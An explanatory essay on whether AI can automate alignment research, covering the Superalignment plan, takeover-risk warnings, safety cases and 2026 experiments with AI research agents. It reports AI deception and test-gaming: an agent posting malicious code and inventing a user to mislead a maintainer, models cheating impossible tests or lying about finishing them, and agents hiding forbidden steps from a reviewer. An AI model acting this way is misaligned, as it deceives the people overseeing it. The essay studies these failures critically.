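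Another worry is that researchers might try to fix a problem and only hide it. If they keep changing a model until their lie detector stops going off, they may have trained it to lie without being detected. Carlsmith answers that this depends on whether they train the model against the detector or, as Leike proposed, keep the detector out of training and use it only as a check.

The objection shows that the evidence will be indirect and that a mistake could be permanent. That is a good reason to demand much stronger evidence than usual, but it doesn't show that the evidence will be worthless. The example of Bob is a little too comforting, though, because people have long experience of handing each other knives and no experience of AIs that could take over. If AIs gain that power gradually, the last safe tests will look a lot like the first dangerous situation, but if they gain it in one jump,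 the tests will be much less informative.

### Whether compute can buy insight

Some critics think alignment is short of ideas rather than labor. If nobody understands what it means for a mind to have a goal, a million copies of a mediocre researcher might only produce more mediocre papers. Carlsmith describes a common version of this view, in which people have to understand a superintelligence as thoroughly as engineers understand a rocket, because any part they don't understand could kill them. On this view, experiments can't provide that understanding, because it requires progress on the nature of minds, values and intelligence.

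Carlsmith calls this "more of a vibe than a hard argument", but accepts some of it. He expects that building a safe superintelligence will take a deep understanding of what one is doing, and that some of the necessary ideas won't be testable when people first need to judge them. However, he thinks the AIs doing the work could have this understanding instead of people. He also points out that even a huge conceptual advance can be testable, as Einstein's theory of relativity was.

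Since Carlsmith wrote this, AI systems have produced many new ideas. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, mentions hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. It is no longer plausible that compute can't produce insight in general. But mathematics is one of the best places to turn compute into reliable results, because people and computers can check a proof.

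There is some evidence from alignment research too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) reports that each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip, so the automated researchers could go through many rounds. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with human ideas didn't improve their results.

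The contest was unequal because each person submitted one idea, while the agents could keep improving theirs. But the ability to try so many ideas is an advantage of automated researchers, and Leike hopes to use compute for this. The greater limitation is that the agents were working on known faults, with benchmarks that showed when they were making progress. They didn't have to find a new kind of fault or decide what the benchmark should measure.

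The original objection, that machines can't supply the ideas, has become much weaker. But machines may supply plenty of ideas about superintelligence that nobody can test. This narrower objection still stands. It is mostly the same as Wentworth's problem, and better checking would help with both.

### Speeding up both kinds of research

AI systems that do alignment research would also speed up capability research, as Leike accepts. Suppose that at human speed alignment would take 20 years and superintelligence would take 10. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment will take two years and superintelligence will take one. Superintelligence still arrives first, and people have less time to notice that something is wrong. For alignment to finish first, AI would have to speed it up more than twice as much as capability research.

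In a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader on the forum LessWrong argued that capability research could be easier to automate than alignment research. Companies can judge capability research by objective measures, such as revenue from AI, while judgments of alignment depend on fallible people. They can also recover from a failed capability project and try again. If this difference is inherent in the two problems, working hard on automating alignment won't remove it.

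Carlsmith sees some advantages for alignment. Alignment experiments often need much less compute than capability experiments. AIs that cheat or flatter their users are a nuisance in capability research too, so companies have a commercial reason to fix these problems. He also thinks safety researchers do little to speed up capability research, because companies already spend so much on it directly. Safety researchers could also focus on using AI researchers well as they become available, without trying to make them available sooner.

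Leike had a different answer in 2023, also in *Lessons from Jan Leike*. He said a company can't get AI to improve itself "without also improving your alignment a lot". This makes sense up to a point, since an AI that won't do what its developers want isn't much use to them. But capability research only requires an AI that does well on tasks its developers can measure. They could build such an AI without knowing what it would do if it had the power to take over.

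When a commenter raised a similar objection, Shlegeris replied that it applies to almost anything that gives AI developers more options, and to most alignment plans that don't include a pause, but that this didn't make it wrong. An alignment team can't fully answer the objection with a technical discovery, because the company decides how to divide its compute and AI labor between alignment and capability research. The company would have to favor alignment heavily or hold capability research back.

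### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped to invent RLHF, led alignment at OpenAI and then headed AI safety at a US government institute. In 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he says he speaks as a private citizen. On November 9, 2026, he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that by a takeover he meant AI systems pursuing goals and running things, with people unable to stop them. Christiano puts the risk over those three years at "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible.

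According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Christiano traced the danger to the way companies train AI. Training rewards a system for getting a high score, which isn't the same as helping people, and systems are learning to game the grading. His example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code to a public software project during a British government test, then invented a second user to persuade the project's maintainer that the code was fine.

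The following week, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he thought a takeover within a year was closer to 10% likely than 1%. He put the chance of superintelligence in that time at about one in three if companies didn't slow down. Better graders and fixes for cheating should help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he thought no single current approach had a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will find a solution during an intelligence explosion, when they are rapidly improving themselves.

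Christiano hopes for something very much like the plan OpenAI announced in 2023, but he warns that it could easily fail. His percentages are personal judgments, though he has spent years working on the methods he is worried about.

### Pausing instead

Liron Shapira, a technology founder, objected to the Superalignment team within weeks of its announcement, in a July 2023 opinion piece for The Information called *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. Shapira and OpenAI disagreed about what a company should do while it doesn't know how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI proposed to fund research and keep building more capable models, and Shapira wanted it to stop building them.

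Christiano now wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms because he thinks their security is so weak that someone could steal the methods. He thinks a company that later slowed down for safety would then lose its lead to the thief. He told Patel that fixing the security would take months, possibly six to 12. He admits that few people share his view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

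Carlsmith supports restraint too, and calls it extremely dangerous to rush through automated alignment research during an intelligence explosion. But he doubts that countries could keep up a long global pause. He also doesn't want to count on the problem being easy or on superintelligence taking decades to arrive. Another alternative is using AI to help develop computer emulations of human brains, which might think much faster than people and still have human values. Carlsmith doesn't find any of these options more comforting than automating alignment research, so he wants people to try very hard to make automation work.

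People who favor a pause for different reasons would need different evidence to change their minds. Better security would address Christiano's immediate concern. Someone persuaded by Wentworth would want to see that reviewers with AI help can catch serious errors in conceptual research, including errors that nobody planted to test them. The dual-acceleration argument would be much weaker if a company showed that its alignment work was advancing faster than its capability work.

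Yudkowsky and Soares would be the hardest to satisfy. Their argument already allows for good behavior from today's models, so they would need a convincing reason to expect the same from an AI that could take over. Researchers might begin to provide one by predicting in detail the behavior of much more capable models before anyone trains them, and being right for several generations in a row.

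## What would count as success and what as failure

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in 2023, it wrote in a footnote that a solution would have to come with "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community". So a method that worked wouldn't be enough if outsiders had no good reason to believe in it. Jan Leike told Filan that the company would need evidence it could show to others in addition to the techniques themselves, and an independent assessment of both.

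OpenAI didn't say who belongs to the community or how many of its members have to agree. The company will probably never meet the standard if everyone has to agree, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, but if only some experts have to, it could choose friendly ones. Experts can also agree on something false, so their agreement can't be the only test.

In the same footnote, OpenAI said it hoped that if confidence stayed low, its findings would let it and the community "plan appropriately", but it didn't promise to stop building more capable models. Leike told Filan that OpenAI would have to say publicly that it had missed its goal, then find out whether it could get more time or needed a different approach.

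Leike also gave Filan earlier dates to judge the team by. By mid-2025 it should have techniques good enough to align an automated researcher, with mostly engineering left to do. By mid-2026 it should have nearly finished that researcher, leaving a year to align superintelligence. He allowed for delays if the models weren't capable enough. OpenAI dissolved the team about a year before the first date, and in September 2026 its automated research intern still needed human direction. The work is therefore well behind the original schedule, although the final deadline is still months away.

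### Four levels of success

People use the word "solved" for very different achievements. These four run from the easiest to the hardest:

| Outcome | Test |
|---|---|
| Published methods that outsiders reuse | Researchers elsewhere apply a method to their own models and get a similar improvement |
| A better-aligned next model | The model misbehaves less than the last one, including on tests its developers didn't train for, and is no less capable |
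| An automated researcher fit for handover | Reviewers can distinguish it from a model that only pretends to be honest, and its safety judgments are accurate |
| A justified claim about a superintelligence | Outside experts accept the argument for its safety before it has the power to do great harm |

Weak-to-strong supervision shows how a company could partly pass the reuse test. The Superalignment team published the problem and the PGR score in 2023, and Anthropic later gave the same problem to its AI agents. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. However, the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size commercial models, so Anthropic had a useful problem and score from its rival but not yet a method it could rely on.

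For a better-aligned next model, the August 2026 study of automated researchers offers an unusually exact test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves on each benchmark:

headroom closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60 to 90 out of 100 gains 30 of the 40 points available, so it closes 0.75 of its headroom. The researchers combined the scores from several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closes 0.8 of the headroom on two benchmarks and none on a third gets 0, while an ordinary average would give it 0.53. They also rejected methods that clearly made a model less capable, and kept one benchmark secret from the agents. For all ten failures, the agents' top method improved the secret benchmark too.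 When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, this version scored almost as well on alignment as the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is good evidence that AI can help align a new model. But the researchers measured only the ten failures they had set out to fix, so the two versions may have differed in other ways.

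An automated researcher has to pass a harder test before handover, because a dishonest model might behave perfectly while people are watching. Leike told Filan that the team would practice on a model it had deliberately trained to deceive. The model might have a harmless secret goal, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase. If the team's usual checks didn't catch this model, they would probably miss a dangerous one too. Researchers could also record how much help the model needed to become a consistent liar, which would show how close ordinary models were to being able to lie consistently.

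The researcher's judgments would have to be accurate as well as honest. Bowkis and colleagues want its assessment of the next model to show low risk and to be calibrated, meaning that things it calls 1% likely happen about 1% of the time. A calibrated estimate of 40% risk would be useful, but it would be a reason not to go ahead. If the next model will also do alignment research, the assessment has to cover whether anyone will be able to judge that model's work.

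The agents in the August study weren't ready for a handover. Monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the true rate may be higher because the monitors may have missed some. Some agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The researchers could exclude those runs because the study had fixed rules and a secret benchmark. After a handover, an AI would work on many problems that have neither.

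Nobody yet knows how to justify a claim about a superintelligence. Leike told Filan that he would want much more confidence than a set of experiments could give, and that he didn't know where that confidence would come from.

In 2023 Leike took solving the problem to mean aligning superintelligence itself, and he called the automated researcher an "instrumental goal" toward that. People who share his optimism often treat safely handing the research over to AI as the decisive step, since they expect AI to do most of the remaining work. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would count it as success only if there were good reason to believe that a system capable of a takeover was aligned. John Wentworth's standard is similar, because he worries that a team will accept a wrong answer about superintelligence from an honest AI. Both sides can therefore agree that Claude is getting better aligned and still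 disagree about whether the problem is close to being solved.

### Bowman's checklist

In 2024 Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote a checklist, as a personal view and not a company commitment, of what a company like Anthropic would have to accomplish. Its deadlines depend on what AI can do. When AI can replace people in any remote job, including AI research, its alignment has to be good but doesn't have to be perfect, because people will probably catch misbehavior before it becomes a catastrophe. Before AI becomes far more capable than people, the company has to solve alignment completely or solve something almost as hard, such as corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down). Bowman listed no tasks for the time after that, when it would probably be too late to recover from a major error.

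The checklist is stricter than Leike's 2023 plan in one respect. Leike was willing to accept an AI researcher that was too inefficient to sell. Bowman thought a company would be in a delicate position if its methods worked only for an in-house assistant under constant expert supervision, because it would also need to release its models and stay in business.

Many of the items aren't research problems. The company has to protect its models from theft and be able to survive the cost of a pause. Its safety policy should be clear enough to work at another company, even one run by someone who thinks the dangers are mostly nonsense. If that company behaved unsafely, everyone should be able to see it. By this standard, the company could fail even if its alignment team did excellent research.

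### Anthropic's three scenarios

What a team needs to achieve also depends on how hard the problem is. In its 2023 *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic described three possibilities and gave itself a different job in each:

- **Optimistic:** Existing methods, such as RLHF, are already mostly sufficient. Anthropic's alignment work would make AI useful sooner and reduce some everyday harms, but it wouldn't be what prevented a catastrophe.
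- **Intermediate:** A catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic's job would be to find safe ways to train powerful AI and get others to use them.
- **Pessimistic:** Nobody can control an AI that is much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's job would be to prove this as well as it could and raise the alarm.

Anthropic also described a near-pessimistic case, in which the world might halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

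These scenarios are hard to tell apart. Anthropic warned that the worst cases could look like the best ones until someone built a very powerful AI. If its methods worked, it expected its models to pass even very hard tests. They might pass because alignment was easy, or because they were good at hiding their real goals. Anthropic thought that interpretability might distinguish these cases and that other approaches almost certainly couldn't. So both an optimist and a pessimist would expect the better audit results that Leike reported in 2026.

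Anthropic has since become more openly doubtful that it will know whether it has succeeded. In 2025 it wrote on its Alignment Science Blog that it was unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and that it was "even less likely that we'll know we've succeeded". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* considers a future in which AI systems build their own successors. It says that alignment might improve with each generation, or rare faults might grow until people lose control, and that people might be unable to build the tools to tell which is happening.

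### Safety cases

Engineers in dangerous industries use a more formal method called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and aircraft and car makers also use them.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method for advanced AI. A developer would list the catastrophes it had to prevent, then argue that the chance of one during a set period was below some limit, such as 0.1%. It could use four kinds of argument:

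- **Inability:** The AI couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- **Control:** The AI couldn't get around the restrictions it has.
- **Trustworthiness:** The AI could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't.
- **Deference:** AI advisers say that the system is safe, and they are at least as credible as human decision-makers.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as AI becomes more powerful. A company planning a handover would need an argument from trustworthiness, and for a superintelligence it would probably also need one from deference. None of the 16 example arguments they examined got full marks on all three criteria: being practical, being strong and being usable on very powerful systems.

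Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what an argument from trustworthiness might look like. They imagined an AI that does research inside a company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. The AI works in an offline data center for about 12 hours, on a problem that would take a person one to two weeks. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data center. They have trained the AI through debate with another AI, and have to defend four claims:

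1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best play possible.
2. Debaters that play this well give wrong answers only a small share of the time.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. Errors at that rate can't lead to an unacceptable outcome.

A debater could make the first claim false by never trying certain winning arguments during training, so that training wouldn't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues had some ideas for ruling this out but no reliable method. The fourth claim holds only where a few mistakes do little damage, so it wouldn't apply to a single decision that could cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet make a strong argument of this kind.

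A safety case is a better standard than the one in OpenAI's footnote, which only requires a company to convince a community. With a safety case, people can see which claim lacks evidence, while members of a community might be unconvinced for many different reasons. However, a company can use a safety case to justify a decision it has already made.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call this "paper safety" and think AI developers are at risk of it. Safety cases for AI mostly rely on tests of a finished model. Aircraft engineers test their planes too, but the case for a plane's safety also depends on decisions they made throughout its design. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the model. An internal alignment team would then have some influence over the design, instead of being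 asked for approval shortly before a launch.

They also explain why a limit such as 0.1% is hard to justify. Engineers usually assess a risk by combining its probability with its severity. If the possible harm is the end of humanity, the severity is effectively infinite, and even a tiny probability looks unacceptable. British regulation requires the remaining risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. This rule is questionable for superintelligence because the company would be weighing its own costs against a danger to everyone.

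### How a team could fail

An alignment team could fail in at least five ways:

- **No results.** None of its methods work when people test them properly.
- **Results that serve only products.** The team makes chatbots more polite and reliable, but its methods stop working when people can't judge the answers. Selling well isn't a sign of this failure in itself. Anthropic argues in its *Core views* that commercially useful methods such as RLHF are a foundation for aligning more capable models.
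- **Results that come too late.** The team finds a good method after the company has already built or released the system that needed it.
- **More capability than safety.** The team's work helps to build stronger models faster than it helps to align them. People who doubt that RLHF was really safety research often have this in mind, because it made language models so much easier to sell.
- **False confidence.** The company believes that it has aligned a system, and it is wrong.

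False confidence is the worst of these because people will act on it. Bowkis and colleagues contrast it with a failure to find any solution. If people know that they can't align the next model, they can decide not to use it. If they wrongly think they have aligned it, they will deploy it and give it work, including research on its successor. Other companies and governments may also worry less when they see the evidence, whereas they would stay as worried as before if the team had produced nothing.

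False confidence is also the hardest failure to notice, because it produces the same papers, high scores and passed tests as success. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, an invisible substance that 19th-century physicists thought carried light. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. An alignment team can't safely wait decades for a correction, as physicists could.

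AIs doing alignment research could make this worse by claiming to have solved problems that they hadn't. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 lied about finishing an impossible task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues cite both as errors that people can currently catch. But the companies knew that these tasks were impossible. If a company asked an AI to align a superintelligence and no available method could do it, nobody would know that in advance.

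A company can make the opposite mistake and distrust an aligned AI. Filan pointed out that this could also make people less safe if the AI would have helped with alignment research. Trusting a misaligned AI is the more serious mistake, because a company may not be able to stop an AI that has taken over, whereas it can start using an AI later if it was too cautious.

### Whether "not yet" would be a success

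There is a strong argument for counting it as a success if the team concluded, with good evidence, that aligning a superintelligence was too hard for now. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, this would be the most valuable thing the team could discover. Leike told Filan that even if alignment turned out to be much harder than he thought, the work would be useful evidence, because experts disagreed so much about the difficulty. The finding would also be unusually believable because the company stood to make a fortune if the answer were different.

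On the other hand, OpenAI's stated goal was to solve the problem, and a warning that it is too difficult would not do that. It is also hard to show that a problem is too difficult, because a team that has tried 50 methods without success might find the answer with the next one. The team would need stronger evidence than a list of failed attempts. For example, it could show that its best methods kept missing deliberately misaligned models, that they missed more of them as the models became more capable, and that outside researchers got the same results.

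The finding would also be of little use if the company ignored it. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the *Core views*, Matuschak objects that the company never discusses the enormous incentives to speed up that it, its funders and its employees will have. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* makes a related complaint, that OpenAI and Anthropic are accelerating a race and that even a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario is a large risk to race toward.

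A well-supported answer of "not yet" would be a success for the researchers, but it would be a success for the company only if it changed what the company did. At a minimum, the company would have to stop building systems more powerful than its methods could align. It would also need to warn governments, move compute from capability research to alignment, and publish enough evidence for others to check the conclusion. It should say in advance what evidence would allow it to start again, because otherwise it would be under pressure to accept the first encouraging result.

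Anthropic has made only conditional statements about slowing down. In 2023 it wrote that in the pessimistic scenario "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems." In *When AI builds itself*, it said it would expect to slow or temporarily pause if other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. It argued that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in the lead. This concern is reasonable if the other companies are less careful. But if the finding were that nobody could control the next system, Anthropic's version would be uncontrollable too, and the company could choose not to build it.

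## Does compute turn into alignment results?

Leike's plan can work only if more compute produces effective alignment methods, not just more research. The best evidence comes from two experiments that Anthropic published in April and August 2026, in which teams of AI agents did alignment research mostly by themselves. In the April experiment, the agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. Their score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 0 when the strong student does no better than its weak teacher and 1 when it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

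The PGR becomes unreliable when the teacher is nearly as accurate as a student trained on correct answers. If the teacher got 60% of questions right and that student got 62%, a one-point chance difference in the accuracy of a student trained on the teacher's answers would change the PGR by 0.5. Researchers therefore look for pairs of models with a large gap in accuracy.

### What the Superalignment team found

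In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on correct answers, then used it to label new examples. They trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones, and trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers to see how well it could do. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest.

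A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also copy the mistakes, and its PGR would be 0. The team hoped the student would do better because a large model has already learned a lot from text. If it can write complicated code, it can probably also tell, at least roughly, whether the code does what the user asked, so the teacher only has to show it which question to answer.

In almost every case the students did beat their teachers, but by very different amounts:

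| Task | PGR after simple training on the weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, but up to 0.4 or more when the two models were close in size | Using models of intermediate size as steps |
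| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | First training the student on similar text without labels |

The worst result was on predicting people's preferences. This was the task closest to real alignment training, because reward models predict preferences in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

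The largest improvement came on the language tasks. Training normally pushes the student to match every label from the teacher. The team added a second reward for being confident in its own answer, even when the teacher disagreed, and the student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The added reward made results slightly worse when the student was small.

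The chess result is a small test of the idea that each generation of models can help align the next. A weak model taught a somewhat larger one, which taught a larger one, and so on up to the largest. This worked better than having the weakest model teach the largest directly. The same method helped only a little on the language tasks, and in early tests on the ChatGPT data it didn't help at all.

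More training could also make the student worse. When the student was much more capable than its teacher, it often improved at first, then began to learn the teacher's errors before finishing one pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points. But the researchers could find that moment only by checking against the correct answers, which nobody would have when training a superhuman model.

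Later theoretical work supports this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the teacher and the training objective. The teacher has to be well calibrated and accurate on new examples, and the student must not train on the teacher's labels for too long. Human teachers therefore need to know when they are likely to be wrong.

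Burns and colleagues gave two reasons their experiment was probably easier than the real problem. A superhuman model will be very good at predicting what a person would say, so it may learn to repeat human mistakes instead of giving its own best answer. GPT-4's training data also included plenty of human writing that was better than its weak teacher's work, whereas a superhuman model's training data may contain nothing superhuman. The team called its methods proofs of concept and didn't recommend using them in products.

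Members of the team also worked on finding recognizable concepts inside GPT-4, building models that point out bugs in code, and making a model's solutions easier to check. OpenAI published that work in mid-2024, after dissolving the team.

### Nine agents working on one score

Weak-to-strong supervision is a convenient problem for automated researchers because they can use the PGR to see at once whether an idea has helped. Wen and colleagues gave it to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was an open Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the student was an open Qwen model with 4 billion. The teacher and student had to compare two chatbot answers and pick the better one. Training a student took less than two hours, and a separate server held the correct answers and returned the score.

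Each agent had its own isolated workspace, where it could propose ideas, write code and run experiments in any order. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and could use each other's code.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

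The comparison favors the agents in some ways. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. They were also adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code for the old ones. And the agents could request as many scores from the server as they wanted, which let them partly tune their methods to the test. The 0.97 is therefore probably a bit inflated, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between it and 0.23.

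The instructions also made a big difference. Each agent began with a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as trying interpretability tools or giving some examples more weight. Without these suggestions, the nine agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and reached a PGR that Anthropic describes as almost triple the human one, which is good but well short of 0.97. A fixed workflow also hurt, because it stopped agents from running a small test before committing to a large one. So a company could gain less from doubling its compute than from adding a few sentences of better instructions.

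### How one of the methods works

Several of the agents' methods try to work out which of the teacher's labels to believe. One that reached a PGR of 0.78 has five steps:

1. Before any training, ask the strong model which of two answers is better. Ask several times, with different wording and with the answers in both orders, and record how strongly it favors one and how much its opinion varies.
2. Estimate how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples. The clues are the teacher's confidence, the strength and stability of the strong model's opinion, and whether the two models agree.
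3. Combine the two opinions with Bayes' rule, which takes the teacher's reliability into account. The result is a probability that each answer is the better one.
4. Train the strong model on these probabilities instead of the teacher's labels.
5. Use the trained model's predictions to improve the estimate of the teacher's mistakes, and recalculate the probabilities. Then repeat steps 4 and 5 once.

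Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this, the probability of A is:

(0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

The method therefore rejects the teacher's answer. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the probability of A drops to about 0.21, so the method accepts the teacher's answer.

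The calculation doesn't use known correct answers, which makes it interesting for supervising superhuman models. But it needs the strong model to make useful predictions before training begins.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The researchers tried two of the agents' ideas on two new tasks, judging solutions to math problems and judging computer code. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human result. The other reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code, where it depended on an ability that the student mostly lacked before training.

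The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the training system Anthropic uses for its products. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the five-step method, which had a PGR of 0.78, not the one that reached 0.97.

The problem arose at the first step, where the base model's preferences between the answers were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had asked it only for a one-letter choice, and they suspect it would have done better if it could have reasoned first.

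The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the effect had "vanished" in production. That is true of the one method Anthropic tried, but one failure is weak evidence that the others would all fail. Still, an alignment team needs methods that improve the models its company will release, and the agents hadn't produced one by April.

### Ten known failures

The August study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a broader test, in which the agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models and improve scores on several benchmarks for each. Two of its researchers also worked on the April study, so it is a follow-up and not an independent replication.

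For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Five other agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then proposed and tested fixes for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues made them write a short paper describing each method before they saw its score, so they couldn't invent an explanation afterward. A separate AI read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for instance by copying the behavior of a stronger model.

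The agents made progress on all ten failures. The last column shows how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one they closed, as Chen and colleagues measured it:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
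| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need | 41% |
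| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The number of attempts doesn't explain the differences, since the agents reached 96% on reward hacking after 44 attempts but 26% on sycophancy after 221. A perfect score may be impossible on some of these benchmarks, but a company still can't assume that doubling the compute will double the progress.

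The fixes transferred better than the one Anthropic had tried in April, and still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a further test, two groups of 12 agents, each given a week, reduced all ten failures together, one group in a model with 32 billion parameters and the other in a model with 72 billion.

The winning methods probably weakened some of the models' general abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged these abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell under the winning methods for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop could be noise, but since all ten scores fell, at least some of the drops were probably real. The method that closed 96% of the gap on reward hacking also lowered the model's score on school math problems by 10 points.

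### Agents and human researchers

The comparison with 28 human safety researchers shows how cheaply agents can find a good fix, but not how much better they are than people. The researchers submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for its experiments.

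On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. But the 85% is an average of the agents' best results from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all the human ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

The people also couldn't test and revise their ideas, which mattered a lot because failing to improve even one benchmark meant a score of zero. On three of the seven failures, none of the human ideas got a valid score above zero. A person who had seen such a result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. The agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score a little. Chen and colleagues accept these points, don't treat the result as a direct contest, and note that researchers at the leading companies might have done better.

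The agents relied heavily on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. When the researchers removed the survey of published research, the agents closed 21% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29%, though this was a single run. Starting from human ideas gave the agents no advantage, but the agents that started without them had still read the same human research, so the experiment didn't show that agents could manage without that research.

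The agents were more original when required to be. In two extra tests, the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel enough. The winning methods did at least as well as the human ideas on the benchmarks, and the judge rated them more novel. In a separate audit of the models' behavior, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

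In the August experiment that comes closest to the Superalignment plan, one Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, had to improve an early version of another, the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The early version had received some alignment-related training, but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release.

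Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not change the training method, and it had to work on all ten failures together. The researchers rejected any solution that made one of the failures significantly worse, made Opus refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to recognize a test. In about 60 hours Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through all of Anthropic's usual training, closed 72%.

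Sonnet 5 got about nine-tenths of the way to Anthropic's own result in two and a half days. This is the best evidence so far that one generation of models can help align the next. It is also much better than the April result on Sonnet 4, which showed little or no improvement, because this time the fix worked on a large commercial model.

But Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve results on the same kind of audit that produced the final score, while Anthropic's usual training also has to address problems the audit didn't cover, such as political bias. This also makes Anthropic's claim that the new method was roughly 15,000 times more efficient too generous. The researchers didn't check whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks. And a two-point difference in capability is much smaller than the difference between people and a superintelligence.

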